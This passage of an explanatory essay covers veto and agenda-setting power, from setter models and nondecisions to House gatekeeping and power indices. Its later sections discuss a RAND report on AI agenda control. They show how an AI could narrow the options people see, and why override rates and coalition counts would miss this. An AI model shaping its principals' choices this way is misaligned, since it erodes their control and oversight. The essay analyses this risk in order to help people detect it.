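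A single vetoer also gains nothing from repeated offers if the proposer knows its preferences. Primo (2002), in *Rethinking Political Bargaining*, lets a single proposer make any number of offers and finds the same outcome as in Romer and Rosenthal's one-offer model. With the fallback at 0, the vetoer at 0.3 and the proposer at 1, that outcome is 0.6. Refusing would not help the vetoer, because the proposer would offer 0.6 again.

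A committee member with a veto can eventually gain much more than protection from losses. Nunnari studies legislators who repeatedly divide a dollar, where each division stays in force until they agree on a new one. If they are impatient enough, the only stable division gives the veto player everything. The veto player can refuse to give back what it has gained, but the others can't protect their shares this way.

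### How the protection fails

A single person's preferences can form a cycle. Someone might compare portfolios by return, safety and ease of withdrawal, and prefer whichever wins on two of the three. If these criteria rank four portfolios as the three voters ranked w, x, y and z, the person will approve y, then x, then w, and end up with a portfolio worse than z on every criterion. Looking ahead wouldn't help, since the earlier calculation applies to any chooser with this cycle.

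Small steps can have a similar effect. Suppose the outcome has reached 0.6 and the vetoer at 0.3 can't notice a change of 0.01. If it approves whatever seems no worse, forty proposals of that size will take the outcome to 1. The vetoer could stop this by comparing each proposal with the original fallback instead of the latest outcome.

Short-sighted approval doesn't harm the vetoer in the simplest case. If the vetoer has consistent preferences and can tell options apart, and if approval changes only the current outcome, each outcome they accept is at least as good for them as the one before, so a series of approvals can't leave them worse off than when they started. Approval becomes risky when it also changes what would happen if they later refused.

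Suppose the proposer offers the vetoer exactly what it wants, 0.3, for a trial year. During that year the old arrangement falls apart, and the fallback slips from 0 to −0.2. By the setter model's formula, the highest offer the vetoer will accept rises from 0.6 to

2 × 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.8.

A proposer who makes one offer after the trial can therefore get 0.8, and the vetoer would be just as badly off if it refused. Compared with keeping the original fallback, the vetoer gains 0.3 in the trial year and loses 0.2 in each later year, so it is worse off overall by the end of the third year. A far-sighted vetoer would refuse the trial or insist on keeping the old arrangement usable. A short-sighted one would accept because the trial offers its ideal. A saver might face this choice if trying an AI's fund meant closing an account that no longer takes new customers.

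The fallback can also get worse without anyone agreeing to a change. In *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, Callander and Martin (2016) study policies that work less well as the world changes, and find that whoever controls the agenda can exploit the pressure to act. Suppose policy is at 0.6 and decay makes it worse for both sides by 0.1. For the vetoer at 0.3, the decayed policy is as bad as a repaired policy at 0.7, so it will accept the repaired one. If the vetoer judges each repair on its own, three more rounds of decay and repair take policy to the proposer's ideal of 1, whereas without decay it would have stayed at 0.6.

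Refusing a proposal is more attractive if it can make the proposer lose its position. In *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (2025), Callander and Martin assume that voters blame the party in power when a decayed policy stays in place, so an opposition that blocks a repair may gain the right to propose. The proposer then moves policy toward the opposition's preference when decay is small and toward its own when decay is large. Their example is the 2024 American border security bill, in which President Biden had made large concessions to Republicans. Senate Republicans blocked it after Donald Trump argued that passing it would help Biden win re-election. The case fits the model, although a party may also reject a compromise because it expects to get a better one after an election.

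Accepted proposals can help the vetoer too. If the vetoer at 0.3 accepts 0.2 and this becomes the new fallback, the most it will accept next time is 0.4 instead of 0.6. A proposer therefore has to consider how each agreement will affect later bargaining. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, analyse this problem when nobody knows who will propose and who will veto in future. They find that today's proposer takes less than it could whenever future proposers and vetoers are likely to both favour reform or both oppose it.

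### Repeated offers to a vetoer with private preferences

A proposer who doesn't know the vetoer's ideal can learn from a refusal. The vetoer knows this and may refuse a good offer in the hope of a better one. In their paper on sequential veto bargaining, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner study a proposer who can keep making offers until the vetoer accepts one.

Suppose the fallback is 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, and the vetoer's ideal is 0.6 with probability 80 per cent and 0.4 otherwise. Each side's loss is proportional to the distance between the outcome and its ideal, and both hardly mind waiting. A proposer who knew the vetoer's ideal could get a vetoer at 0.6 to accept 1 and a vetoer at 0.4 to accept 0.8. But a vetoer at 0.6 prefers 0.8 to 1, so if the proposer starts at 1 and comes down after each refusal, this vetoer will wait, and the proposer gets an average outcome of only about 0.8.

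It can do better by making a low offer first. If it offers slightly less than 0.2, the vetoer at 0.4 accepts. The vetoer at 0.6 refuses, because 1 is as close to its ideal as 0.2 is. The proposer now knows that it faces the vetoer at 0.6 and has no reason to offer anything below 1, so the vetoer accepts 1. The average outcome is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

Ali and colleagues call this "leapfrogging". Compared with an outcome of 0.8 for everyone, it benefits the proposer and the vetoer at 0.4 but hurts the vetoer at 0.6. With leapfrogging, a proposer's offers may move away from the vetoer after a refusal, whereas Cameron and McCarty had predicted that Congress would make concessions when it passed a vetoed bill again.

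When the vetoer's ideal could lie anywhere in a range that includes the fallback, there can be an equilibrium in which the proposer gradually lowers its offers and a patient vetoer gets roughly its own ideal. Under some conditions there is also an equilibrium with leapfrogging, in which the proposer does almost as well as if it could commit to all its offers in advance. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to "norms", meaning what each side expects the other to do.

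Repeated proposals can therefore help either side. They help both when losses grow with the square of distance and the vetoer's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, because the full menu is already the proposer's best arrangement. But when losses are proportional to distance and the vetoer's ideal is probably high, a single offer of 1 can be better for the proposer than the full menu. If everyone expects concessions, that proposer would do better with only one chance to make an offer.

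These results assume that an accepted offer is final. Suppose the proposer could instead reopen the agreement. After the vetoer accepted 0.2, the proposer would conclude that the vetoer's ideal was 0.4 and propose 0.6, the most such a vetoer would accept with 0.2 as the fallback. But 0.6 is the other vetoer's ideal, so that vetoer would also accept 0.2 and wait for the next proposal. The proposer could then no longer learn from the response to the first offer which vetoer it faced.

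## Issues that are never put forward

A proposer who likes the fallback can often get its way by proposing nothing. Suppose the fallback is 0.8, the proposer's ideal is 1 and the vetoer's is 0.3. The vetoer would like a lower outcome, but the proposer prefers 0.8 to anything lower, so it proposes nothing. Policy stays at 0.8 because the vetoer can reject proposals but cannot make one.

When a sole proposer blocks a change by not proposing it, no vote takes place. In the early 1960s the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that their colleagues missed this kind of power because they studied only decisions that people made openly.

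### The second face of power

*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) opens with the observation that sociologists who studied American towns regularly found that a few people held most of the power, while political scientists regularly found that it was widely spread. Bachrach and Baratz thought that each group's methods had largely determined its findings.

Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), one of the political scientists' best-known studies, examined decisions in New Haven, Connecticut. For each decision, Dahl recorded who had initiated the option that won, who had vetoed other people's options and who had proposed options that failed. He then counted each participant's successes and defeats. This method treats both proposing and vetoing as signs of power. But Dahl studied only decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations, which were already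 public issues. If a group had kept another subject from coming up, his count would not have included that success.

Bachrach and Baratz called the power to keep issues from being raised the second face of power. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they used "nondecision-making" to mean limiting decisions to "safe" issues that don't threaten the people who benefit from present arrangements. A town council that debates a smoke ordinance and votes it down has decided to do nothing, whereas a nondecision occurs when nobody raises the issue because everyone expects the effort to fail.

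Issues can go unraised without anyone giving an order. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed Schattschneider's phrase "mobilization of bias" for the values, customs and procedures that regularly favour some people over others. Their example is a small town that the researchers Vidich and Bensman called Springdale. School administrators there had serious grievances, but rural values prevailed and few professionals held leading positions. The town also traditionally decided everything by unanimous vote, which favoured people who liked things as they were. The administrators kept their grievances to themselves.

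A lack of open conflict doesn't always mean that the proposer is in control. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority will probably like. Congress passes them all, but the president may be the one giving way. Similarly, if the fallback is 0 and the vetoer wants 0, a proposer with its ideal at 1 may not bother to make an offer. The record then shows no offers and no refusals, just as it does when the fallback is 0.8 and the proposer is the one resisting change. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to find out who wanted something different.

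### Air pollution in two steel towns

Air pollution was an issue that people in American cities had good reason to raise but often didn't. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes (1974) discusses at length in *Power*, the political scientist Matthew Crenson asks why some cities took up the issue so much later than others. The neighbouring cities of Gary and East Chicago, Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air, but East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962.

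US Steel had built Gary and was responsible for its prosperity, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson concluded that for a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue of air pollution because people expected US Steel to object. When activists later pressed for a law, the company's executives agreed that air pollution was terrible but took no position on what to do about it. "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" one activist said. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act. Even then, Crenson found, US Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it.

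US Steel had no formal right to propose or veto an ordinance. The issue stayed off the agenda because the people who could have proposed one worried about how the company would react. A researcher who looked only at the city's rules would have missed the company's influence.

Two towns are too few to settle the matter, especially as Gary had a strong party organisation and East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance. Crenson therefore used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power. It also tended to be less likely to become one where parties were strong, because cleaner air doesn't produce the specific benefits that party machines look for. But where industry had a strong reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to emerge. These comparisons support Crenson's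 explanation of Gary, although leaders may have thought industry powerful partly because they had seen it avoid regulation.

Crenson also found that cities concerned with business and industrial development tended to ignore dirty air. A proposer may be able to keep one issue off the agenda by raising others. For example, if an AI sends its owner a new portfolio to consider every month, the owner may be less likely to consider paying off the mortgage instead.

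The Gary case also depends on what residents wanted. Lukes thinks it safe to assume that they would rather not be poisoned, provided that cleaner air didn't mean losing jobs. That is a large proviso in a town that relied on one company. Some residents may have kept quiet because they valued their jobs more than cleaner air. US Steel wouldn't take a clear position, so they had to guess how much they were risking. They may have overestimated it, as Oregon's voters seem to have overestimated the harm of a failed school budget.

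### Changing what people want

Bachrach and Baratz looked for grievances that people had but couldn't get onto the agenda. If researchers found none, they had to presume that people agreed with the present arrangements. Lukes thought this left out the most effective use of power, which is to stop people from having grievances in the first place. For example, people may accept their position because they can't imagine an alternative or have learned to see it as natural or ordained by God. Lukes called this the third dimension of power.

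In the setter model, this kind of power moves the vetoer's ideal point. With the fallback at 0, the vetoer's ideal at 0.3 and the proposer's at 1, the outcome is 0.6. If the proposer first moves the vetoer's ideal to 0.5, the vetoer will accept 1, which is no worse than the fallback by its new ideal. But 1 is 0.7 away from its old ideal, while the fallback was only 0.3 away, so the veto no longer protects what the vetoer originally wanted. This goes further than the persuasion in the earlier models, where the proposer controlled what the vetoer learned about its ideal but couldn't change it.

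The old ideal may not be the right one to use, since people also change their minds for good reasons. Lukes answers that a person's real interests are what they would choose when relatively free of the other party's power. The political scientist Nelson Polsby had already objected that appealing to real interests lets an analyst dismiss anyone who disagrees as mistaken about their own good. Lukes replied that one can look at what people do when they get a chance to escape. In India, many Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which offered hope of escaping caste discrimination.

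The conversions are good evidence that these people didn't fully accept the caste system, but weaker evidence that anyone had shaped their wants. The converts may have objected all along and kept quiet until they saw a way out. James Scott takes roughly this view of dominated people in general, arguing that they always resist, openly or in secret. If he is right, many of Lukes's cases belong to the second face of power after all.

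In the book's second edition, Lukes also corrected its definition of power. The first edition had defined exercising power over people as affecting them in a way that goes against their interests. Lukes later accepted that a party can have power without using it, and can be powerful by serving others' interests. By this standard, a proposer who always offers what the vetoer wants may still have a great deal of power.

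### Bills that never reach the floor

In *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins argue that the majority party in the US House of Representatives gets much of its influence by deciding which bills members vote on, and relies less on telling them how to vote. For example, a committee chair can refuse to schedule hearings on a bill, or the speaker can delay it.

Suppose the median member of the House has an ideal policy of 0.3 and the majority party has an ideal policy of 1. If a bill reaches the floor, members amend it to 0.3, the median member's ideal. The party will release a bill only if it prefers 0.3 to the present policy, so it blocks changes to any policy between 0.3 and 1.7, since these are all closer to 1 than 0.3 is. In general, if the median member's ideal is *f* and the party's is *p*, with *f* below *p*, the party blocks changes to every policy between *f* and 2*p* − *f*.

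The House can still raise every policy below 0.3, as the party wants, but it can lower only those above 1.7. If few policies are that high, nearly every bill that reaches the floor will move policy in the party's direction, without the party ever having to outvote the median member.

The table compares this gatekeeping right with an ordinary veto, which the party could use after seeing the final bill. As before, an indifferent party says yes.

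| Present policy | Outcome if the party is a gatekeeper | Outcome if the party has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When the present policy is 1.5, a party with a veto would accept 0.5, which is just as far from its ideal of 1. A gatekeeper keeps the bill off the floor because members would amend it to 0.3 once it was released. In this example, replacing the party's veto with a gatekeeping right never helps the party and sometimes hurts the median member badly. Both could do better if the House could promise to stop at, say, 0.6. The majority party can sometimes avoid this problem by restricting amendments, but then it has a proposer's power as well as a gatekeeper's.

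Cox and McCubbins date the majority party's control of the agenda to 1890, when the House adopted rules named after Speaker Thomas Reed. Before then, the minority also had ways of blocking bills. Wikisum's *Setting the agenda*, a student summary of their book, describes how they tested this using final-passage votes on House bills from 1877 to 1998. They judged whether a bill would move policy left or right by which side's members supported it. The proportion of bills that would move policy towards the majority party rose abruptly with Reed's rules. Once the rules became permanent, it was over 80 per cent in a typical Congress.

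The 80 per cent figure alone could have another explanation. When an election moves the House to the right, more existing policies end up to the left of its median member, so more bills would probably move policy to the right even without a gatekeeper. The abrupt rise when the rules changed is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence that controlling the agenda mattered.

Cox and McCubbins also found that the majority party is rarely "rolled", meaning that bills seldom pass when most of its members oppose them. This evidence is weaker, because Patterson and Schwartz (2020) found in *Parties, agendas, and roll rates* that chance alone would produce roughly the same low rates. Cox, Kousser and McCubbins made a more informative comparison in *Party power or preferences*, using state legislatures where the agenda rules changed without a big change in membership. Majority parties were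 rolled less often when they controlled the agenda, though the effect wasn't enormous.

House members can overrule the gatekeeper with a discharge petition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House*, a petition needs the signatures of 218 of the 435 members. After seven more legislative days, a member who signed can announce a motion to take the bill away from its committee. Cox and McCubbins doubt that this helps much, because overruling the leadership usually takes too much effort. The House also publishes the signers' names, so majority party members who sign have to defy their leaders openly.

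The long record supports their doubts. According to Axios' *Congress rebuilds this rare "Hail Mary" tactic into a major new weapon* (2025), only 44 of the 676 petitions since 1935 had reached 218 signatures, and only seven had become law. Members have since used the procedure much more successfully. Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026) reported in May that a record eight petitions had reached 218 signatures in the current Congress. The Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership* (2026) reported that six of the eight bills had passed the House. A petition on a long-stalled veterans' benefits bill reached 218 signatures in September, according to Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026).

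By May, however, only one of the eight had become law. Several others had stalled in the Senate, which does not have to vote on a bill just because the other chamber was forced to.

### Can anyone observe a nondecision?

Polsby and another political scientist, Raymond Wolfinger, thought that researchers couldn't study nondecisions properly. For everything that happens in a town, countless other things don't, and an outsider can choose whichever of these suits a favourite theory. Wolfinger added that when people don't make a demand that a theory predicts, either somebody has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and the lack of a demand isn't enough to show which.

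In their 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz had already considered a simpler objection than Wolfinger's, that nobody can observe something that didn't happen. They answered that although a nondecision is invisible, a researcher can observe both the grievance and the obstacles to raising it. This works well for Springdale, where the administrators knew what they wanted and why they hadn't asked for it. When people don't express a grievance, a comparison can help. East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done without US Steel's dominance, and the House before Reed's rules gives some idea of what a later House might have voted on.

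Wolfinger's objection is much stronger when there is neither a grievance nor a good comparison. Bachrach and Baratz themselves accepted that a researcher then can't tell genuine agreement from enforced agreement, and suggested leaving the problem to philosophers. This is a serious difficulty for Lukes, whose third dimension of power is supposed to work by preventing grievances.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept adds nothing that researchers couldn't learn by analysing decisions. Bachrach and Baratz had made themselves more open to this criticism in a 1970 book by defining a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. This makes nondecisions easier to observe, but it also means researchers can study them like any other decision. The definition also fits Springdale poorly, since Bachrach and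 Baratz had said that the administrators' silence there was not caused by anyone else's decision about their grievances.

In their reply, *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), Bachrach and Baratz accused Debnam of contradiction for holding that decision analysis can observe these acts while calling them non-events that nobody can observe. Even if they are right, that doesn't show that researchers need a separate concept. A better answer is that Dahl's method would have missed what happened in Gary for years, because there was no decision to count. Researchers can study such cases with familiar methods such as interviews and comparisons, but they have to know to look for them.

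Debnam also complained that the concept mixes up covert control, where somebody deliberately keeps an issue off the agenda, with the mobilization of bias, which can keep an issue off without anyone intending it. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a dean won't let a university search for a new professor, the university can overrule or replace the dean. In Springdale, replacing one person would probably have done little for the school administrators while the custom of unanimous votes remained.

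### Whether the approver can raise an issue

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), describes three ways people could lose control of collective decisions. Organisations may remove people from decision-making roles or give AI systems decision-making power. The third way, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI agenda control, leaves people making the decisions but lets AI systems shape which alternatives reach them. Their model measures these changes by tracking which groups have enough power to settle a decision.

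In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. An AI can leave out an option without trying to hide it. For example, software built to compare portfolios may never suggest paying off a mortgage because nobody included that option. In Debnam's terms, this would be closer to the mobilization of bias than to covert control, and an investigator looking for bad intentions would find none.

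Boudreaux suggests monitoring how often people override an AI's recommendations. The override rate might show that people have stopped examining the recommendations, but it is a poor way to detect missing options. An owner may approve every portfolio because each is reasonable, and never learn that paying off the mortgage would have been better. The rate can also fall because the AI has learned what the owner will refuse and stopped suggesting it, in which case the veto is influencing the AI as it should.

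A more direct test is whether the approver can put an issue on the agenda when the proposer doesn't want it there. The approver must also be able to propose an answer. In the example with the fallback at 0.8, suppose the vetoer could force the proposer to make an offer but couldn't make one itself. The proposer could offer 1, the vetoer would refuse, and policy would stay at 0.8. If the vetoer could propose 0.3 without needing the proposer's consent, the outcome would be 0.3. A discharge petition partly meets this requirement because it forces action on a particular bill, rather than one the leadership chooses. A "suggest something else" button doesn't meet it if the AI writes every suggestion.

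A formal right to raise issues isn't enough if people are afraid to use it, as Gary shows. One test is whether the approver has ever raised something the proposer wanted to avoid and got a decision on it. If everything the owner of the savings has approved in the past five years was the AI's idea, the owner may have liked those ideas, but there is no evidence that the owner could have got anything else.

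The owner also has to think of the missing option. Boudreaux, who worries about accepting whatever an AI provides, tries to write down ideas before asking one. An owner who did this once a year could compare the list with the AI's proposals and ask why the AI had never proposed something on it, such as paying off the mortgage.

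## Ways of measuring who controls the outcome

Researchers have measured power in several ways, which can give different results for the same bargain. In the usual example, the fallback is 0, the vetoer's ideal outcome is 0.3, the proposer's is 1, and the vetoer accepts the proposer's best offer, 0.6. Depending on the measure, the two parties have equal power, the vetoer has all of it, or the proposer does.

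### Decisive votes

The best-known measures can be calculated from the voting rule alone. If a company's three shareholders own 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the shares, and a motion needs more than half, the owners of 49 per cent and 1 per cent have equal voting power. Neither can pass a motion without the largest shareholder, and either one is enough to give the largest shareholder a majority.

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) introduces an index that shows this. The index treats shareholders as joining the supporters of a motion one at a time, and the one whose shares first create a majority is pivotal. Each shareholder's score is the fraction of all possible orders in which they are pivotal. The largest shareholder is pivotal in four of the six orders and the others in one each, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

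The Banzhaf measure, which John Banzhaf published in 1965, instead assumes that everyone votes yes or no independently and with equal probability. A shareholder's score is the probability that their vote decides the result. The largest shareholder's vote decides it unless both of the others vote no, so the largest shareholder scores 3/4. Each of the others scores 1/4. One of Shapley and Shubik's aims was to expose bias that the designers of a voting system didn't intend, and measures like these can do that.

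When two parties must both agree, the Shapley–Shubik index gives each of them 1/2, because each completes the required pair in one of the two possible orders. The Banzhaf measure also gives each 1/2, because one party's vote matters only when the other votes yes. Neither calculation includes who writes the proposal, so the scores stay the same if the parties swap roles, even though the outcome then falls from 0.6 to 0.3. According to *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, Shapley and Shubik's definition covers only the power that comes from a right to vote, in a system where voting alone determines outcomes.

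Felsenthal and Machover (2000) argue in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* that the Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index concern different things, though they look alike. The Banzhaf measure captures a member's influence over whether a bill passes, while the Shapley–Shubik index captures the share a member can expect of a prize that the winners divide among themselves.

If we use the Shapley–Shubik index to predict shares of a prize, we can compare its predictions with what happens in bargaining. Suppose a proposer and a vetoer divide a dollar, and both get nothing if the vetoer refuses. The index predicts 50 cents each, but in the setter model the proposer takes the whole dollar. If a coin toss decides who makes the offer, each party can expect 50 cents. The index therefore fits this bargain only when both parties are equally likely to propose.

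Kalandrakis proves a much more general result about a committee that divides a fixed sum. Chance determines who proposes in each round, and nobody receives anything until a proposal passes. He shows that setting each member's chance of proposing can produce any division of the members' expected gains, however patient they are and under any voting rule in which extra supporters never hurt a proposal.

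One of Kalandrakis's examples is a committee of three in which one member's vote alone decides. Both indices give that member all the power. But if the member proposes only about 3 per cent of the time and the others share the remaining chances equally, the member can expect one ninth of the money and the others four ninths each. When one of the others offers a twelfth, the member accepts, because the next offer would probably be just as small. Votes still matter in Kalandrakis's account, because changing the voting rule can change what members get even if their chances of proposing stay the same.

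Felsenthal and Machover defend measures that ignore preferences. They argue that a constitution should outlast the governments that first use it, so its designers have reason to treat the voting rule as "an empty shell" and disregard what the present members want. This is a good reason to leave out preferences, but not the right to propose, which a constitution can also assign. To the related complaint that the indices can't handle the European Union's procedures, they reply that simple voting games can be combined into very complex ones. But even a complex game shows only which sets of yes votes are enough to pass a bill.

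### How far the outcome moves

Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, measure power using both preferences and the rules for making proposals. One of their measures is how far the outcome would move if a party wanted something slightly different. The party's responsiveness is the change in the outcome divided by the change in the party's ideal outcome.

If the vetoer's ideal rises from 0.3 to 0.31, the most it will accept rises from 0.60 to 0.62, so the proposer asks for 0.62. The outcome moves twice as far as the ideal, so the vetoer's responsiveness is 2. If the proposer's ideal moves from 1 to 0.99 or 1.01 instead, the proposer still asks for 0.60, the most the vetoer will accept. The outcome doesn't change, so the proposer's responsiveness is 0.

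This reverses once the vetoer's ideal passes 0.5. The vetoer would then accept the proposer's ideal, so the outcome moves one for one with it and doesn't respond to small changes in the vetoer's ideal.

A responsiveness of 2 is no better than 1, because the outcome moves in the direction the vetoer wants, but too far. When the vetoer's ideal rises to 0.31, the outcome rises to 0.62, and the gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.31. Napel and Widgrén also ask whether the change in the outcome matches the change in what the party wants. It does for the middle member of a three-person committee that decides by majority and lets everyone propose. That member has a responsiveness of 1 and gets exactly what they want.

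Responsiveness also describes only small changes. If the proposer's ideal fell from 1 to 0.4, the outcome would fall to 0.4. Napel and Widgrén allow for larger changes, and for changes in what a party does rather than what it wants. In the example, the vetoer could change the outcome from 0.6 to 0 by refusing the proposal, and the proposer could do the same by proposing nothing. Each could therefore change the outcome by at most 0.6. But the proposer could also have obtained 0.2 or 0.45, whereas the vetoer can choose only between 0 and what the proposer offers.

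Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler object to measures that depend on preferences. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* quotes them as arguing that we can learn nothing intelligible from such measures about power as a "generic ability". One might agree, because it seems odd that a party could lose all its power through a slight change in its preferences. In the example, the vetoer's responsiveness drops from 2 to 0 if its ideal rises from 0.49 to 0.51, although it has the same right to refuse as before.

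Averaging responsiveness over all the preferences that the parties might have can reduce this problem. In Napel and Widgrén's example, a proposer makes one offer to a council of five and needs four votes. Everyone's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the fallback is 0. The proposer can ignore the most reluctant member, so the member with the second-lowest ideal limits what the proposer can pass. On average, the proposer's responsiveness is 0.625 and each member's is 0.15. If the council acts as a single vetoer with the second-lowest ideal, its responsiveness is 0.75, more than the proposer's.

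With a single vetoer instead of a council, the same calculation gives the proposer 0.75 and the vetoer 0.5. The proposer does worse against the council because the second-lowest of five ideals is usually fairly low, so the council's limit restrains the proposer more often. These averages describe a right more fairly than a single case does, but they depend on which preferences one thinks likely. For example, if the vetoer's ideal is always between the fallback and half the proposer's ideal, the vetoer's average is 2 and the proposer's is 0.

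### Gain and closeness

Another approach is to compare how much each party gains from the agreement. The outcome is 1 away from the proposer's ideal under the fallback and 0.4 away under the agreement, so the proposer gains 0.6. It is 0.3 away from the vetoer's ideal in both cases, so the vetoer gains nothing. On this measure the proposer has all the power.

This is close to how Kalandrakis measures power. Gain helps someone decide which right to bargain for, since it shows what the right would bring them. It is less useful for comparing rights in general, because it also depends on the fallback. If the fallback were 0.3, the vetoer would refuse every change and the proposer would gain nothing, even with the same right to propose. And as Romer and Rosenthal showed, a proposer can gain more simply because the fallback gets worse.

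Measuring closeness to each party's ideal gives the opposite ranking, because the outcome is 0.3 from the vetoer's ideal and 0.4 from the proposer's. In 1999 Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed an index of this kind. They averaged each member's distance from the outcome over many possible preferences and fallbacks, and counted a member as powerful if that average was much smaller than the average for someone with no vote.

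Napel and Widgrén object that the index measures success rather than power. They imagine a group of boys who vote each afternoon on what to do, with their leader making the proposals. The leader's little brother joins them but has no say. He often likes the same things as his brother, so he is happier with the group's choices than the boys who vote are. The index would therefore rate him as more powerful than they are.

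Felsenthal and Machover are more favourable to the index. They prove that under certain conditions it equals the Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant. Each voter's ideal must be equally likely to be anywhere on a circle or a similarly symmetrical shape, and independent of the others' ideals, which rules out a voter like the little brother. The fallback and the proposed bill must also be random, so the proof that closeness measures influence doesn't cover a proposer that chooses a bill to suit itself.

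Closeness is still useful for judging how well a decision suits the people it affects. If the owner of the savings wants a cautious portfolio and gets one, they may not care whether the veto, the AI's good advice or coincidence produced it.

### Power and luck

The philosopher Brian Barry distinguished power from luck in a 1980 article, "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Barry called the increase in that probability when you try "decisiveness". On this view, if Mexico's interests match those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but not more powerful.

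For example, suppose two parties must both approve a motion, and each votes by tossing a coin. A party that votes no always gets its way, because one no vote defeats the motion. A party that votes yes gets its way half the time, so overall each party gets its way three quarters of the time. Someone with no vote who also picked a side by tossing a coin would get their way half the time. In Barry's terms, that half is the party's luck, and the remaining quarter is its decisiveness.

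Felsenthal and Machover point out that Barry's decisiveness is exactly half the Banzhaf measure, although Barry had dismissed Banzhaf's index as a "gimmick". Barry's measure is also the one that Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. Removing luck in this way therefore doesn't help distinguish a proposer from a vetoer.

Barry's more general idea of comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise is more helpful. Suppose the vetoer's ideal is 0.7. The proposer offers 1, and the vetoer gains 0.4 compared with the fallback. But the outcome would also be 1 without the veto, so the vetoer is lucky that its ideal is close to the proposer's. A vetoer at 0.3 gains nothing compared with the fallback, but it has some power because its veto keeps the outcome from going to 1.

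The same comparison is possible for the right to propose. If nobody could propose, the outcome would stay at 0 and the proposer at 1 would be 0.6 worse off. If the other party proposed instead, the outcome would be 0.3 and the loss would be only 0.3. So the value of a right depends on what replaces it, and there may be no single correct way to separate a party's power from its luck. Widgrén and Napel (2012) make a more modest claim in *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player*, describing outcomes near a party's ideal as "often just lucky".

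The political scientist Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea to what he called systematic luck. Capitalists often get what they want from governments without doing anything, because politicians who hope to be re-elected avoid damaging the economy. Dowding considers capitalists lucky rather than powerful if they couldn't respond when someone challenged their interests.

Lukes and Haglund think this approach attributes too much to luck. Businesses influence politicians by deciding where to invest, even when they have no political purpose. Capitalists also have more power in some countries than in others, partly because of political choices, as the history of welfare provision in Scandinavia suggests. Describing their advantages as luck discourages people from asking who made those choices and whether they could be changed. This matters for a case like Gary, where US Steel hardly needed to act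 because others expected it to object.

They are right that a party can have power without doing anything. The vetoer at 0.3, for example, restrains the proposer without ever refusing an offer. Barry's definition allows for this, because it concerns what a party could do. It is harder to decide which alternative to compare the actual situation with. For US Steel, the alternative might be a Gary with several steel companies, or one in which US Steel had publicly promised not to oppose a pollution law. The company might look powerful in one comparison and less so in the other.

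### Coalitions of people and AIs

Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures for tracking how AI affects people's power over collective decisions. All three concern decisive coalitions, the groups able to settle a decision. The measures are how these coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

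A board of five that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, each with three members. All ten are all-human if every member is human. Replacing one member with an AI leaves four all-human coalitions, replacing two leaves one, and replacing three leaves none, so the people can no longer decide by themselves. A count of seats would miss the differences between these replacements, because each one changes the count by the same amount. The first removes six all-human coalitions, while the third removes only one but also lets the AIs outvote the people.

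Now suppose the board stays all human, but an AI replaces the chief executive who used to draw up its options. The board still has ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If only voters count as members of a coalition, none of the three measures changes, however much the new proposer affects what the board approves.

One could count the proposer as a member of every decisive coalition, since nothing can pass unless it proposes something. Replacing a human proposer with an AI would then change who is in the coalitions, but giving the AI a veto over someone else's proposals would change them in the same way. If the owner of the savings and the AI must both agree, the only decisive coalition contains the two of them, whichever one proposes. Like the older power indices, the measures would therefore stay the same if the two exchanged roles.

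Moon and Boudreaux treat agenda control separately and recommend testing for it. Such tests would have to go beyond counting coalitions, which can't detect agenda control. So would the minimum levels of human participation they suggest for important decisions. If the rule required a human in every decisive coalition, a board that only ever voted on an AI's proposals would satisfy it.

Their model also identifies an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An owner who manages savings alone fits this description, and so does any group that decides everything unanimously. The end state is therefore alarming only if the coalition leaves out people who ought to have a say. Boudreaux told RAND that he would also track how much time people have for decisions and whether an AI handles one task or many. These measures could show that people are relying more on AI,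 but not whether the options it offers suit them.

### What control would have to mean

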